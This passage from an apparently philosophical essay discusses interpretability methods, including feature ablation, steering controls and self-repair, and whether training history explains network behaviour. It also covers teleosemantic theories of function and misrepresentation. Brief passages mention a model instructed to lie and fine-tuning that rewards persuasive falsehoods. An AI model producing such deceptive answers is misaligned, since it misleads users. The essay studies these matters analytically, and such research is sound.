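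The researchers chose the shared features partly for their estimated effect on the margin, which may have favored them in the comparison. But that estimate does not explain the result by itself, because the features at the top of the gradient list alone flipped only about 5% of answers. When the researchers chose the features on half of the data and tested them on the other half, the gap narrowed to 12.2% for shared features against 8.5% for probe-only ones. In the one layer of one model that the study covers, a feature's alignment with a good truth probe was a poor guide to whether the model used the feature to answer.

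Researchers can also trace a feature's use through the weights, without running any text. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, multiply the feature's directions by the weight matrices around it to estimate four things:

- which input tokens tend to activate the feature
- which output tokens it makes more likely
- how it changes what a position in the text looks for through the next layer's attention heads
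- how it changes the amount of attention that this position attracts

The last two would be hard to discover from a list of top passages. A feature might help direct attention without corresponding to any recognisable topic, and an automatic labeller would still propose a topic for it. However, the method covers only a feature's direct connections to the input, the output and the next layer's attention, so it misses anything the feature does through the other layers.

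Liu and Deng also found that in Llama 3.1 8B, features in early layers mostly matched input tokens, while features in late layers mostly matched output tokens. "Responds to" may therefore be the better description for an early feature, and "promotes" for a late one.

### Matched controls

Changing almost any part of a network has some effect, so a researcher needs to compare that effect with the effect of a similar change elsewhere. Liu and Deng paired each feature that they expected to promote a particular token with another feature from the same layer. The second feature had a similar size and was active at the same place in the same text, but its weights did not link it to a coherent group of tokens. Across 16 sets of tests, removing the first feature changed the token's logit more than removing the second did in 88% to 100% of pairs. The median change ranged from 0.8 to 7.1 for the first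 features and from 0.02 to 0.13 for the second. If the other logits stay fixed, a change of 0.8 multiplies or divides a token's odds by about 2.2, and a change of 0.13 does so by about 1.1.

They repeated the comparison for features with a predicted role in attention. At the median, removing a feature that they expected to direct where a position attends changed the relevant attention 43 to 2,161 times as much as removing its partner. For features that they expected to attract attention, the median was 9 to 37 times as much. Researchers can therefore use the weights to identify features with a causal role, but these results don't show which of the model's larger capacities those roles serve.

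Controls for steering have to match the total size of the push. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen suppressed three Qwen features, one for disclaimers, one for philosophy of mind and one for wonder. Suppressing any one at −500 left recipes and tyre-changing instructions intact. Suppressing all three, each at −500, often kept a recipe's layout but filled it with invented codes such as "Vc. 100+". The three directions sum to a vector of length 1.91, so the total push was 500 × 1.91, or about 955. A fair comparison is with pushes of about 1,000 along a single direction.

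A strict automatic check found invented codes in 7 of 72 answers under joint suppression, but in only 6 of 2,400 when the researchers used random directions at a strength of −1000. They also tried five other sets of three features with the same combined length and found no invented codes in 360 answers. These controls rule out that any push of that size, or the loss of any three active features, produces this kind of damage. Random directions did reduce the variety of vocabulary to 0.65 of normal, so the comparison is between different kinds of damage.

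Suppressing the philosophy feature alone with a push of similar size produced codes in 1 of 90 answers. This suggests the combination matters in Qwen, although the confidence intervals overlap slightly. In Llama, suppressing one feature with a push as large as the joint one damaged the text about as much as suppressing three, so the apparent joint effect in that model may have been due to the size of the push.

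### Limits of intervening on a finished network

Interventions often produce activations that the network would never have on real inputs. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) uses a circle to show that this can happen even when every number comes from a real input. Suppose that all natural activations for some category lie within a distance r of a central point, with one at (r, 0) from the centre and another at (0, r). A researcher who takes the first coordinate from one and the second from the other gets (r, r), which is outside the circle, about 1.41r from the centre. Grant and colleagues found unnatural activations with three common methods, including replacing activations with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction.

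The shift is harmless if it doesn't affect the rest of the network's computation. It can mislead if it activates a pathway that real inputs never use, because the output may then match the researcher's hypothesis for the wrong reason. Better interventions can remove much of this problem. Grant and colleagues added a penalty for unnatural activations to one method, which reduced the shift in a model with 7 billion parameters without reducing the method's accuracy. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) describes steering along the curved surface where natural activations lie, rather than along a straight line that leaves the surface.

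Compensation by other components can also hide a contribution. Suppose one component adds 5 to the score for the right answer, and a later one subtracts 40% of what the first adds. Together they contribute 3. Ablating the first removes its 5, but the later component then has nothing to subtract, so the score falls by only 3. The later component follows the same rule before and after the ablation, although it may look as though its behavior changed to make up for the loss.

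Ahmad and colleagues argue that this explains self-repair, the tendency of a network to recover partly from an ablation. In each of four models, they varied the activity of the one or two neurons most responsible for true-or-false answers. Of 81 later directions that these neurons could affect, 68 changed their contribution roughly in proportion, and 52 of those opposed the signal. They selected the directions for their link to words about truth and used a single task, so the explanation may not cover every case. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) instead attributes about half of the recovery it measured to a general "backup" response by the remaining heads and layers. After researchers removed ten attention heads from GPT-2 XL, this response supplied 0.51 of the 0.97 logits that the network regained. Testing interventions of several sizes helps distinguish the explanations, because the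 results should form a straight line if the opposition is constant and bend if a backup switches on. Better measurement can therefore overcome much of this limit too.

Joint effects are harder to deal with because the effect of ablating one head can depend on which others are still active. GPT-2 Small has 144 attention heads, and earlier research had identified eight of them as backups for a group that copies the right name into a sentence. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) reports that ablating heads one at a time scored 0.60 at identifying these backups, where 0.5 is chance. When the researchers ablated the main group beforehand, the score rose to 0.94. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (2026) describes a head that normally works against the right name but helps to produce it once researchers ablate the main group.

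Testing components together reveals such effects if the researcher knows which ones to combine. A dictionary of 16,384 features contains about 134 million pairs and more than 700 billion sets of three. Improving each intervention does not reduce the number of combinations to search. A researcher who finds no effect from removing a feature alone therefore cannot conclude that it has no function.

### How the function depends on the capacity

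Even with an ideal intervention, the researcher would have to choose which of the network's capacities to study, and a component that matters to one capacity may contribute nothing to another.

In Tiwari and colleagues' experiment, a model instructed to lie answered 40.3% of 800 statements correctly. If the 16 shared features helped it to follow that instruction, removing them should have raised its accuracy. Accuracy fell to 33.0%, so the experiment does not support calling them deception features. Ablation changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and only 4 from "False" to "True", which suggests that the features mainly made the model more likely to answer "True". A researcher who measured only accuracy might have concluded that they helped the model to be honest.

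The three Qwen features also contribute to more than one capacity. They supply introspective language in an account of how the model talks about itself, and together they seem to help supply sensible content in an account of how it writes recipes. Both can be causal-role functions of the same features, although the second was not found until someone tested recipes.

Sometimes a component hinders the capacity under study. GPT-2 Small has a head that suppresses whichever token the model is about to predict. If the capacity is naming the right person, the head mostly hinders it and so has no function in Cummins's sense. The same head could still have a function in an analysis of how the model avoids excessive confidence. Researchers can use ablation to measure the head's effect on either capacity, but not to determine which capacity the head is for.

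## Deciding whether past training can explain present behaviour

According to the explanatory-relevance objection, a network's training history cannot help explain its present behaviour, because its present weights already determine what it does. Ablation and steering, moreover, require only the finished network. If the objection succeeds, selected-effect functions explain nothing about how a network behaves today.

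### The objection and its formal core

The argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. A network's weights and its input determine the probability of every output.
2. Two networks with the same weights therefore behave alike on every input, even if their histories differ.
3. If a fact could have been different without any change in the weights, the input or the behaviour, it does not explain the behaviour.
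4. A component's selected-effect function is a fact about the network's history.
5. Therefore, a component's selected-effect function does not explain the network's behaviour.

If what a feature represents depends on its selected-effect function, as most teleosemantic theories hold, then by the same argument what it represents does not explain the behaviour either.

Premises 1 and 2 describe how computers run networks, and premise 4 follows from the definition of a selected effect. The dispute is about premise 3.

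The formal core of the argument is an equation. Let H be the training history, W the weights, x the input and Y the output. Then

P(Y | W, x, H) = P(Y | W, x)

Someone who knows a network's weights and input learns nothing more about its output from its training history. Statisticians say that the weights W "screen off" the history H from the output Y. Take a network with a single weight w, which gives the answer "yes" with probability 1 / (1 + e^(−wx)). If w is 2 and x is 1.5, the probability is about 0.95, whether gradient descent moved the weight to 2 or somebody typed it in. Ablation and steering can't distinguish the two cases either, since the same intervention has the same effect in both.

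For the equation to hold, W and x must include everything from the past that still affects the run. If an assistant reads notes saved from earlier conversations, those notes are part of the input. If a model keeps learning while people use it, W means the weights at the moment it produces the output.

### Networks and people without the usual past

Suppose that network A learned by gradient descent to close Python strings, and that someone arrived at exactly the same weights for network B by accident. The accident matters because a copy of A would have its weights as a result of A's training, so on Millikan's definition its parts would plausibly inherit the functions of A's parts. A's quote detector then has a selected-effect function that B's lacks, yet a complete account of how A closes a string applies word for word to B.

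Swampman is the human version of this case. Donald Davidson described him in 1987 as an accidental replica of Davidson himself, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy stresses that no machine copies Davidson to make him. Davidson's friends would notice nothing wrong, but on standard teleosemantic theories Swampman has no beliefs, desires or perceptions of his surroundings.

Some defenders of these theories reply that people are so used to intricate things having a design history that they wrongly assume functions and thoughts in an imaginary case that lacks one. Another reply resembles Millikan's comparison with fool's gold. People in 1700 could imagine water that was not H₂O, even though such water is impossible, and a Swampman with beliefs may be impossible too. David Papineau allows that Swampman might have beliefs, but says that teleosemantics describes what beliefs are in the actual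 world, where no such creature exists.

These replies may save the theory of content, but they don't answer the explanatory-relevance objection. If Swampman has no beliefs but raises his arm exactly as Davidson would, it is hard to see what Davidson's beliefs add to an explanation of why Davidson's arm rises. *The Dilemma of Ahistorical Teleosemantics* (Hundertmark, 2023) lists several philosophers who conclude that historically determined content is epiphenomenal, meaning that it has no effects of its own.

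An alternative is to base functions on present dispositions. The philosopher Bence Nanay, for example, holds that a trait has the function of doing whatever would contribute to the organism's fitness if the trait did it. Hundertmark argues that such theories face a dilemma. If the relevant dispositions depend on the organism's actual condition, an injury or an unfavourable environment could leave its mental states without content. If they depend on what would happen under standard conditions, the theory needs a way to decide which conditions are standard. A sugar cube wrapped in cling film still counts as soluble because we ignore the film. Hundertmark thinks the most plausible way to decide what to ignore for organisms is to appeal to past selection or design, which would make the theory depend on history again.

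Some real networks also get their weights without training. In 2023, Lindner and colleagues at DeepMind released Tracr, a compiler that translates a short program into the weights of a transformer, the kind of network behind current language models. One of their programs computes, at each position in a text, what fraction of the characters so far are "x". For "xacx", it outputs 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2. In the compiled network, one layer marks every "x" with 1 and everything else with 0, and an attention head in the next layer averages these marks over the positions so far.

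This explains how the network gets its answers without referring to gradient descent, so training history is not necessary for an explanation of how a network works. Unlike Swampman, however, a Tracr network does have a history, though not one of training. It contains an "x" marker because a programmer wrote one into the source code.

### Why a trait exists and why an individual has it

Philosophers of biology had a similar argument long before anyone applied it to neural networks. Cummins held that a genetic plan builds an organ regardless of what the organ later does. He conceded that natural selection can "trim the set" of such plans, but he thought this explains why there are single-celled organisms with contractile vacuoles (small chambers that pump out excess water), not why those organisms have them.

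Elliott Sober made a similar distinction in *The Nature of Selection* (1984). If a school admits to a classroom only children who already read at a certain level, the admission rule explains why everyone in the room reads at that level, but not why any particular child does. Sober argued that natural selection likewise explains the make-up of populations but not the traits of individuals. Neander replied in 1988 that this underrates cumulative selection. When selection makes one useful variant common, the next improvement is more likely to arise in an animal that already has the first. Selection therefore helps create complex organs as well as preserve them. Sober answered that this still does not explain why a given individual has the organ, and the dispute continues.

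Whoever is right about animals, the argument is much weaker for networks. McClamrock notes in passing that Cummins's point assumes a structure that simply follows from the genes, and that in learning or training a structure's effects might change that very individual. Gradient descent does this thousands of times. If a faint quote detector slightly lowers the loss at step 1,000, the gradient strengthens it, and the component at step 2,000 is stronger partly because of what it did earlier in the same network. Training resembles teaching the children in the room more than choosing them at the door. (A company that trains five models and releases the best one does choose at the door.)

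García-Valdecasas and Deacon (2023), in *Biological functions are causes, not effects*, object that natural selection is only a passive filter on traits, while organisms do the physical work. This objection doesn't transfer well to gradient descent, because the training program calculates each change and writes it into the weights. Their example of William Harvey is stronger. He discovered what the heart does two centuries before Darwin, and his account of the circulation did not need natural selection.

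### The phylogeny fallacy

In 1990, Lickliter and Berry coined the term "phylogeny fallacy" for the mistake of using a species' evolutionary history (its phylogeny) to explain how an individual develops. Rama (2024), in *The Phylogeny Fallacy and Teleosemantics*, describes it as answering a "how" question with a "why" answer. For example, calling a bird's song an evolved instinct explains almost nothing about how the growing bird comes to sing it.

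Rama applies this to theories of content. Individual people make mistakes at particular times. If a man takes a drug and misperceives the plant on his balcony, the drug's effects on his brain explain the change, because his evolutionary history has not changed. Rama also argues that selection cannot be what makes a state mental, since human hands also evolved by natural selection and do not represent anything, so hands and beliefs must differ in how they work.

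Rama's main claim is that there is a gap between facts about populations, which determine selected effects, and facts about the individual that behaves. He does not conclude that every selected-effect theory commits the fallacy. For a trained network the gap is narrower, because the same network has both the history and the behaviour, but the risk of confusing the two questions is just as great. For example, "This attention head finds the earlier name because training rewarded the model for naming the right person" could be mistaken for an explanation of how the head works. Even if it is true, it leaves out which positions the head attends to, what it copies from them, and how later layers use the result.

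### Dretske on triggering and structuring causes

Fred Dretske considered the general form of this objection. *It Is What You Think* quotes his comparison with a brick that breaks a window. The fact that the brick was made in Hoboken makes no difference to the window breaking, and the fact that a brain state is a belief may be just as irrelevant to the movements it causes.

He answered by distinguishing two kinds of cause. *Psychological vs. biological explanations of behavior* illustrates the distinction with a computer. Moving the mouse is the triggering cause of the cursor's movement. The hardware and programming are its structuring causes, because they explain why moving the mouse moves the cursor rather than, say, printing a page. Ludwig (1993), in *Dretske on Explaining Behavior*, uses a thermostat. A fall in temperature triggers the heater, while the person who wired the thermostat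 to the heater rather than the washing machine supplied the structuring cause.

Dretske held that psychology explains why an inner state C causes a movement M. In his account, C represents some condition F if learning connected C to M because C indicated F. In a code model, C might be the signal for an open double quotation mark, and M a rise in the probability of closing the string with the same mark. The prompt triggers this process, which training structured by connecting C to M when C was a good guide to how strings ended.

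According to *Can mental representations be triggering causes?* (2003), a common complaint was that Dretske had explained why a type of state causes a type of movement, when people wanted to know how content matters on each occasion. Terence Horgan made this kind of criticism. When we say that Ann left because she thought the meeting was over, we mean that what she thought mattered when she left, not only when her brain was acquiring its connections.

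*An Argument for a Quasi-Dretskian Approach to Causal Explanation* (Maestrello, 2013) presents Jaegwon Kim's exclusion principle as a challenge to Dretske's view. The principle is, roughly, that nothing has two complete and independent causal explanations. Dretske hoped to avoid the conflict by having physiology explain M and psychology explain why C causes M. But in a network, the weights between C and M completely explain why C causes M today. A defender of Dretske can reply that the two explanations are not independent, since training produced those weights. That seems right, but then the training history contributes only through the weights.

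Ludwig also argues that the function arises too late to explain why C causes M. On Dretske's account, C acquires the function of indicating F when learning connects C to M because C indicated F. C already causes M by the time it has the function, and C's earlier success in indicating F explains the connection. This is a good argument, and it applies equally to selected effects in networks. A quote detector's earlier contributions to lowering the loss helped to shape the weights. When we say that it now has the function of detecting quotes, we report this history without naming a further cause.

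Ludwig also points out that one belief can lead to many different behaviours. Someone who believes you have insulted him may hit you, plot your downfall or do nothing, depending on what else he believes and wants. If learning connected the belief to one response, that history does not explain why the belief now produces another. Features in language models raise the same difficulty, since they affect outputs on prompts unlike anything in the training data.

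### Millikan on how a device normally works

Millikan's notion of relational functions helps explain how a function can cover new cases. Millikan (2021), in *Explanation in Biopsychology*, gives the example of a copying machine, whose general function is to reproduce whatever page someone feeds into it. Given a particular page, it therefore has the function of producing that page's pattern, even if no machine has ever produced it before. The circuit that copies the type of an opening quotation mark to the end of a string could have a function of this kind. If training selected it for matching whichever mark came first, the same function covers strings that are not in the training data.

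She answers the objection mainly by questioning what needs explaining. Biologists, she says, study how parts work when they work properly, which may be rare. Most little fish are eaten by bigger fish, but a biologist studying their behaviour wants to know how they avoid being eaten. A complete table of a fish's responses would not by itself show which responses belong in that study.

This describes much of biology reasonably well, and interpretability researchers do something similar. When they explain how a circuit closes strings, they usually start with the cases where it closes them correctly. Training history could justify that choice, but that doesn't show that history affects the output once the weights are given, and Millikan isn't trying to show that it does. Someone deciding whether to deploy the network also needs to explain the failures, even if no selected function covers them.

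Shea (2018), in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, finds a further gap in Millikan's argument that what we know about humans does not extend to Swampman because humans are a historical kind, united by descent. Only some generalisations about humans depend on descent. Swampman would fall if he walked off a cliff, for example, just as humans do. Millikan therefore needs to give a reason for thinking that generalisations about content depend on descent.

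### Shea on success and failure

Shea tries to explain why history matters. He starts from the idea that representations explain success and failure, as the accuracy of a traveller's map explains whether they arrive or get lost. History matters because, in simple systems, it helps determine which outcomes are successes.

He illustrates this with a machine that moves along a line. The details below follow his design, with numbers added. One register, r, tracks the machine's position, and another, t, holds a fixed value of 10. The machine computes

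δ = t − r

and moves until δ is zero. From position 4 it has δ = 6 and moves forward, while from 15 it has δ = −5 and moves back. Because it reaches 10 from many starting points, and returns there when someone pushes it away, Shea calls reaching 10 a robust outcome.

Now suppose that a random fault changes t to 13, and the machine then reliably goes to 13. Judged only by its present dispositions, it has become good at reaching 13. But if there is a charging point at 10, and the machine is still running because it recharged there in the past, going to 13 is a failure, and the wrong value in a register explains it. For Shea, an outcome becomes a function of such a machine when the machine produces it robustly and natural selection, learning or the machine's own survival has stabilised it. Deliberate design can also provide the necessary history.

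He makes the same point with two creatures that come into existence by accident. Catcher reliably grasps moving objects, and Misser reliably reaches slightly too far to one side. At first, nothing makes one right and the other wrong. Shea accepts this result for simple systems, but leaves open whether a Swampman with conscious thoughts would have content from the start. He adds that his creatures would soon acquire functions by learning or by surviving. A network with frozen weights cannot learn, so network B would have to get its functions from something else, such as people keeping it because it is useful.

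Shea also thinks that representations make explanations more general. A monkey that has learned to choose the bucket with more objects may see the objects in many arrangements and reach for the bucket with many different movements. An explanation in terms of number covers all of these cases, whereas one that follows each pattern of light and each muscle has to list them separately. In a rifle, by contrast, the trigger moves the firing pin in the same way every time, so saying that the pin "represents" the pulled trigger adds nothing to the explanation.

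This is a strong argument for describing some mechanisms in terms of what they track, but it doesn't support appealing to history, because an accidental duplicate of the monkey would respond to number in the same way. On Shea's account, history adds the distinction between success and failure and a basis for prediction. Selection and learning tend to produce robust outcomes together with inner mechanisms that track the world, so someone who finds part of this cluster has reason to expect the rest.

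Shea says he is neutral on whether content causes behaviour. Content might explain behaviour the way squareness explains why a peg won't go into a round hole, although particular bits of wood do the pushing. His reply therefore doesn't dispute the screening-off equation but changes what needs explaining. The weights and input explain why the machine stops at 13, but they don't make stopping there a mistake.

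### Why these weights and not others

The simplest reply to premise 3 is that it would rule out every remote cause. Suppose a faulty seal lets water into a car's fuel tank, and the engine stalls. Once we know how much water is in the tank, knowing the state of the seal doesn't help us predict whether the engine will stall, so the water screens off the seal. But a mechanic who blames the seal has still explained something, because no water would have got in if the seal had been sound.

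Training stands in the same relation to behaviour:

H → W → Y

Holding W constant blocks the only path from H to Y, so H makes no further difference. If we change the history and let the weights change with it, the outputs can change too. Suppose engineers train the same architecture on code in which every string ends with a double mark, whatever mark opened it. Tracking the opening mark would not help this network predict the closing one, so it would probably complete a string that began with a single mark differently from the original network.

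Whether training history is relevant depends on the contrast in the question. If someone asks why the model closed this string with a double quotation mark when it closed the last one with a single mark, the two inputs and the weights explain the difference. Training history becomes relevant if they ask why the model has weights that match the closing quotation mark to the opening one, rather than weights that always produce a double mark.

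This reply defends historical explanation in general, but not every claim about selected effects. The random starting weights are also part of the history, and they may explain why neuron 41 became the quote detector and neuron 97 did not, but that explanation has nothing to do with function.

### History as evidence about the mechanism

A fact can be evidence for something without causing or explaining it. A falling barometer does not cause a storm, but it is a good reason to expect one. Because training produces a network's mechanism, a record of training can be evidence about that mechanism, even for a researcher who only cares about how the finished network works.

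An example with invented figures shows how much this might help. Suppose a component in a code model is active inside double-quoted strings. It may track which type of string is open, or it may follow the most recent quotation mark. The two mechanisms behave alike on most strings but differ on "it's late", where the apostrophe is the same character as a single quotation mark. A researcher initially considers the two mechanisms equally likely.

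Saved checkpoints then show that the component grew stronger just as the loss fell on strings containing apostrophes. Let the probability of finding this be 0.8 if the component tracks the open string and 0.2 if it follows the most recent mark. Bayes' rule says:

new odds = old odds × (probability of the evidence on one hypothesis ÷ probability on the other)

The odds rise from 1:1 to 4:1 in favour of tracking, which is a probability of 80%.

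The researcher then runs direct tests, intervening each time on the component in a string with an apostrophe. The result fits tracking with probability 0.9 if the component tracks the open string, and with probability 0.3 if it does not, so each result that fits triples the odds that the component tracks the open string. For simplicity, the example assumes that the tests are independent of each other and of the checkpoint evidence, given the mechanism.

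| Tests that fit tracking | Probability of tracking without the history | With the history | Difference in percentage points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 50.0% | 80.0% | 30.0 |
| 1 | 75.0% | 92.3% | 17.3 |
| 2 | 90.0% | 97.3% | 7.3 |
| 3 | 96.4% | 99.1% | 2.7 |
| 5 | 99.6% | 99.9% | 0.3 |

The history always multiplies the odds by four, but this changes the probability less and less as direct evidence comes in.

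Training history can also mislead. A result that does not fit tracking has probability 0.1 if the component tracks and 0.7 if it follows the most recent mark, so it divides the odds of tracking by seven. After one such result, a researcher without the history would put the probability of tracking at 12.5%, while one who relied on it would still put it at 36.4%. After two, the figures are 2% and 7.5%. If the component does follow the most recent mark, the researcher who relied on the history takes longer to reach the right conclusion, but further tests correct the error.

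If researchers knew the mechanism completely, its history would add nothing, as the screening-off equation implies. They usually know far less. They can store every weight in a large model without knowing what the weights jointly do, and they cannot test every combination of features or every input. History is most useful when direct tests are hard to run or when nobody knows which test to run. A checkpoint record might lead researchers to test apostrophes, or to suspect that a component is left over from an earlier stage of training.

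Tracr is an extreme case, because someone who has the source code of a compiled network knows its mechanism almost for certain before running any tests. Lindner and colleagues proposed using such networks to check interpretability methods, since the correct answer is already available. These networks show that explaining a mechanism doesn't require training, but they also show how informative a record of a network's origin can be.

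### How much of the objection survives

None of the replies refutes the screening-off equation, but Premise 3 fails because it would also imply that the leaky seal cannot explain the stalled engine. Without Premise 3, it does not follow that training cannot explain present behaviour. The argument still supports the narrower conclusion that history affects a frozen network's outputs only through what it has left in the weights and the input, and that a selected-effect function is not an extra cause alongside them.

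Suppose a researcher writes, "The model closed the string correctly because this component is a quote detector." This could be a claim about what the component causes in the trained model, which doesn't depend on the training history. It could also be a claim that training selected the component because it detected quotes, which does depend on that history. But the sentence is false if it means that having this function affected the output in addition to the effects of the activations and weights.

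The word "correctly" raises a separate issue, because the weights determine which mark the model produces but not which mark is the right one.

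## Choosing the standard by which a component counts as failing

Interpretability reports sometimes describe a component as misfiring, failing or misrepresenting something, which implies a comparison between what it did and what it should have done. A component malfunctions when it doesn't do its job, and it misrepresents when its activity represents something false. A component can misrepresent without malfunctioning. If a fox at dusk looks exactly like a dog, even the best possible dog detector will fire, and its signal will be false although nothing in it is broken.

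Suppose an image model has a feature labelled "dog" that fires on a clear photograph of a fox. Whether this is an error depends on where the standard comes from.

### Why a causal role is not enough

A description of the dog feature's causal role includes its response to the fox as well as to dogs, just as a description of the deception feature included its response to surprise parties. By that description, the response to the fox isn't a mistake, and "dog" is just a slightly inaccurate label.

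The frog that strikes at pellets raised the same difficulty, which *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) calls the disjunction problem and credits to the philosopher Jerry Fodor. If the feature meant whatever causes it, it would mean "dog or fox", and adding causes to its meaning in this way can turn any apparent error into a success.

Counting which responses are typical of a feature doesn't show which ones are errors. Suppose that out of 1,000 photographs on which the feature fires, 950 show dogs, 40 show foxes and 10 show wolves, and only one of the dogs is a Mexican hairless. If an error were just an unusual response, firing on the hairless dog would be a worse error than firing on a fox. Saying that the feature contributes to the model's capacity to label dogs correctly doesn't help either, because "correctly" already assumes a standard.

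### Three verdicts on the fox

One possible standard is what training kept the feature for. Suppose that the training labels separated foxes from dogs, and that the feature's activity lowered the loss by 0.2 on an average dog photograph and raised it by 0.5 on an average fox. With 100 dogs for every fox, the total reduction over 101 photographs is

100 × 0.2 − 1 × 0.5 = 19.5

Suppose that during training, a feature's firing on dogs lowered the loss and its firing on foxes raised it. Training then kept the feature because of the dogs and in spite of the foxes, so firing on a fox is an error. If the labels had grouped both animals as "canines", firing on foxes would also have lowered the loss and would count as a success, whatever researchers call the feature. If the training data contained no foxes, the training history may not show whether the feature's function is to detect dogs or any animal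 with a doglike face.

This verdict helps engineers choose a repair. If the labels separated the animals, training was already pushing against the error, and more fox photographs would strengthen that push. If the labels merged them, more training of the same kind would only strengthen the behaviour, so the engineers need new labels.

Another standard is the use that people make of the model. Rangers who use it to find stray dogs get a false alarm from the fox. A poultry farmer who wants to know about anything that might raid the henhouse gets a useful warning from the same activity. This verdict tells a debugger whether the behaviour is worth fixing, and for whom. It also bears on how cautious the system should be. If missing a dog costs the rangers nine times as much as a false alarm, they should accept an alert whenever the probability of a dog is above

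1 / (1 + 9) = 10%

Even a well-adjusted system will then raise some false alarms about foxes, but the rangers' purpose doesn't explain why the feature fires on foxes.

The researcher can also stipulate that "dog" means a domestic dog. By that standard, the feature is wrong on 50 of the 1,000 photographs. But renaming it "doglike animal" removes all 50 errors without changing any weights, so the errors measure how well the label fits, which helps the researcher decide whether to trust it. The definition matters more if an engineer builds an alarm that sounds whenever the "dog" feature fires, but only because the feature then has a use.

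| Training labels and use | What training kept it for | What people use it for | Stipulated meaning, "domestic dog" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Separate labels, rangers | Error | Error | Error |
| Separate labels, farmer | Error | Success | Error |
| Merged labels, rangers | Success | Error | Error |
| Merged labels, farmer | Success | Success | Error |

Training can cause an error even when something else sets the standard for calling it an error. When the labels are merged and the rangers are the users, the fox counts as a fault because of the rangers' purpose, and the training labels explain how the fault arose. Someone debugging the network therefore needs to know both how it is used and how it was trained.

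### The argument for deployment functions

*Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* is a 2026 conference abstract that defends the standard of use. Metasemantics is the study of what gives a word or an inner state its meaning. The abstract is by Iwan Williams (ESPP, 2026), who is also the first author of *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*.

Williams first defines deployment function for a whole AI system, which has the function of doing G if people design, deploy or use it to do G. A chatbot that a company deploys to answer factual questions has that function even if its training only rewarded predicting the next token. A component has the deployment function of doing F if it contributes to G by doing F. This resembles Cummins's definition of a causal role, except that G is something people want from the system, rather than any capacity an analyst decides to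 explain.

One objection is that nobody designed the components. According to Williams, Hurshman argued in 2024 that the parts of opaque networks have no functions derived from intentions, because engineers lack the necessary beliefs about how the parts work. For example, an engineer who doesn't know that the dog feature exists cannot intend it to do anything.

Williams replies with the example of Roman concrete, which is unusually durable in seawater. Some of its minerals form plate-like structures that resist fracture. The Romans could not have conceived of these structures, but Williams holds that forming them was still the minerals' function, because that made the concrete do what the Romans wanted. In the same way, people's purpose for a whole network can give functions to parts they know nothing about.

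The example answers Hurshman well because it shows how an intention about the whole can apply to a part the makers do not know about. It is less useful for choosing between use and history. If Roman builders kept a recipe because harbours built with it lasted, the minerals also have a selected effect. To separate the two accounts, we have to consider the first batch. On Williams's account, its minerals already had their function because the builders wanted concrete that would survive in the sea, but on a selected-effect account they did not have it yet.

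Williams sets three requirements for an account of functions in AI systems. It should be normative, so that a component can malfunction rather than merely play a different causal role. It should also allow for misrepresentation, and be relevant to what interpretability researchers are trying to explain. He thinks that selected effects and deployment functions both meet the first two requirements, but that only deployment functions meet the third.

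Read strictly, the definition gives a component a function only if the component contributes to the system's purpose, so a part that contributes nothing cannot malfunction. Cummins's account has the same problem with a heart that cannot pump. Williams avoids it by referring to a component's "characteristic contribution". This is easy to apply to the rangers' dog feature, which helps on most photographs and fails on the fox. It is harder to apply to a feature that stopped working altogether when engineers rounded the weights to fit the model on a cheaper camera. One would have to compare the damaged model with intact copies or with its own earlier state. The second comparison relies on some history, though not the history of what training selected.

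Williams supports the requirement of relevance by arguing that the aims of interpretability are largely ahistorical. Researchers attribute contents to a model's internal states in order to predict its failures, reduce bad behaviour and build models that serve people better. They usually want to know how a component contributes to the tasks people use the model for now, even if training stabilised it in a different role. This argument is about what researchers want explained, and it doesn't depend on the stronger claim that past selection cannot explain present behaviour.

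Interpretability research seems to be mostly about what the finished network does. Olah and colleagues' arguments about curve detectors and Gao and colleagues' work on closing strings are both examples. Building better models is a partial exception, because an engineer who wants the next model to tell foxes from dogs has to find out what in the training made this one confuse them. But the engineer is looking for the cause of the confusion, and the standard that makes it a fault can still come from the rangers.

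### The argument for training

Philosophers who ground content in training often want content that does not depend on people's interests, which deployment functions cannot provide. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, ask whether a language model's internal states can be about the world independently of the meaning that people project onto them. If a state is about dogs only because rangers want to find dogs, its meaning depends on the rangers. That may be acceptable for debugging, but it would not satisfy someone who wants to know whether the model's states have any meaning of their own.

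In the version of their paper published in 2026, Coelho Mollo and Millière require a state to carry information about something in the world and to have a history of selection that gave it the function of carrying that information. They argue that a model that learns only from text can meet the first requirement because people who live in the world wrote the text. They compare this to how people learn about quarks or ancient cities from books and diagrams.

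They rely mainly on fine-tuning to meet the condition about selection. When developers train a chatbot to answer accurately, its success depends on how the world is, so training tends to keep states that carry the relevant facts. They argue more tentatively that training to predict text can sometimes be enough. A model that learns to predict legal moves in a board game may develop states that track the pieces, because tracking them improves its predictions. If one of these states indicates a black piece on a square that holds a white one, the state is false, whether or not anyone has ever found a use for the model.

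The argument from fine-tuning depends on what fine-tuning rewards. If human raters score answers without checking the facts, states that track what raters find convincing would raise the score at least as well as states that track the truth. A feature that helps produce a persuasive falsehood would then be doing what training kept it for, even though the developers wanted accuracy. The falsehood would still count as an error by the standard of use, and the training history would explain why the model makes it.

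A history of selection can also give a feature narrower content than its label suggests. Coelho Mollo and Millière say that a model with image input still needs the right learning history to represent more than patterns of pixels. If training only required the dog feature to track a visual pattern that dogs share with foxes, its activity on the fox is accurate. They also raise the possibility that a model's contents are partly or wholly "alien", because its training and its conditions of success differ so much from ours. The feature might then track a category people have no word for, and neither "dog" nor "canine" would be the right standard for calling its activity on the fox an error.

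*Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein, 2024) proposes the simpler rule that a configuration of weights gets its function from its role in reducing the loss during training. This rule doesn't settle what the configuration tracked when it reduced the loss. A state that helps a model continue sentences about dogs might track dogs or only the word "dog".

Butlin, whom Williams cites as another defender of the historical approach, argued in 2023 that ordinary language models represent words rather than the things those words refer to. He holds that what an artefact represents depends on its proper function, the intended performance that guided its making and so gave it its form. A later use that did not shape the artefact gives it only an "expedient" function. If developers shape a medical chatbot to diagnose patients, it could represent a rash. GPT-3, an early large language model,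 learned only to continue text, so in Butlin's view it can represent the word "rash" but not rashes, even if people use it to answer medical questions.

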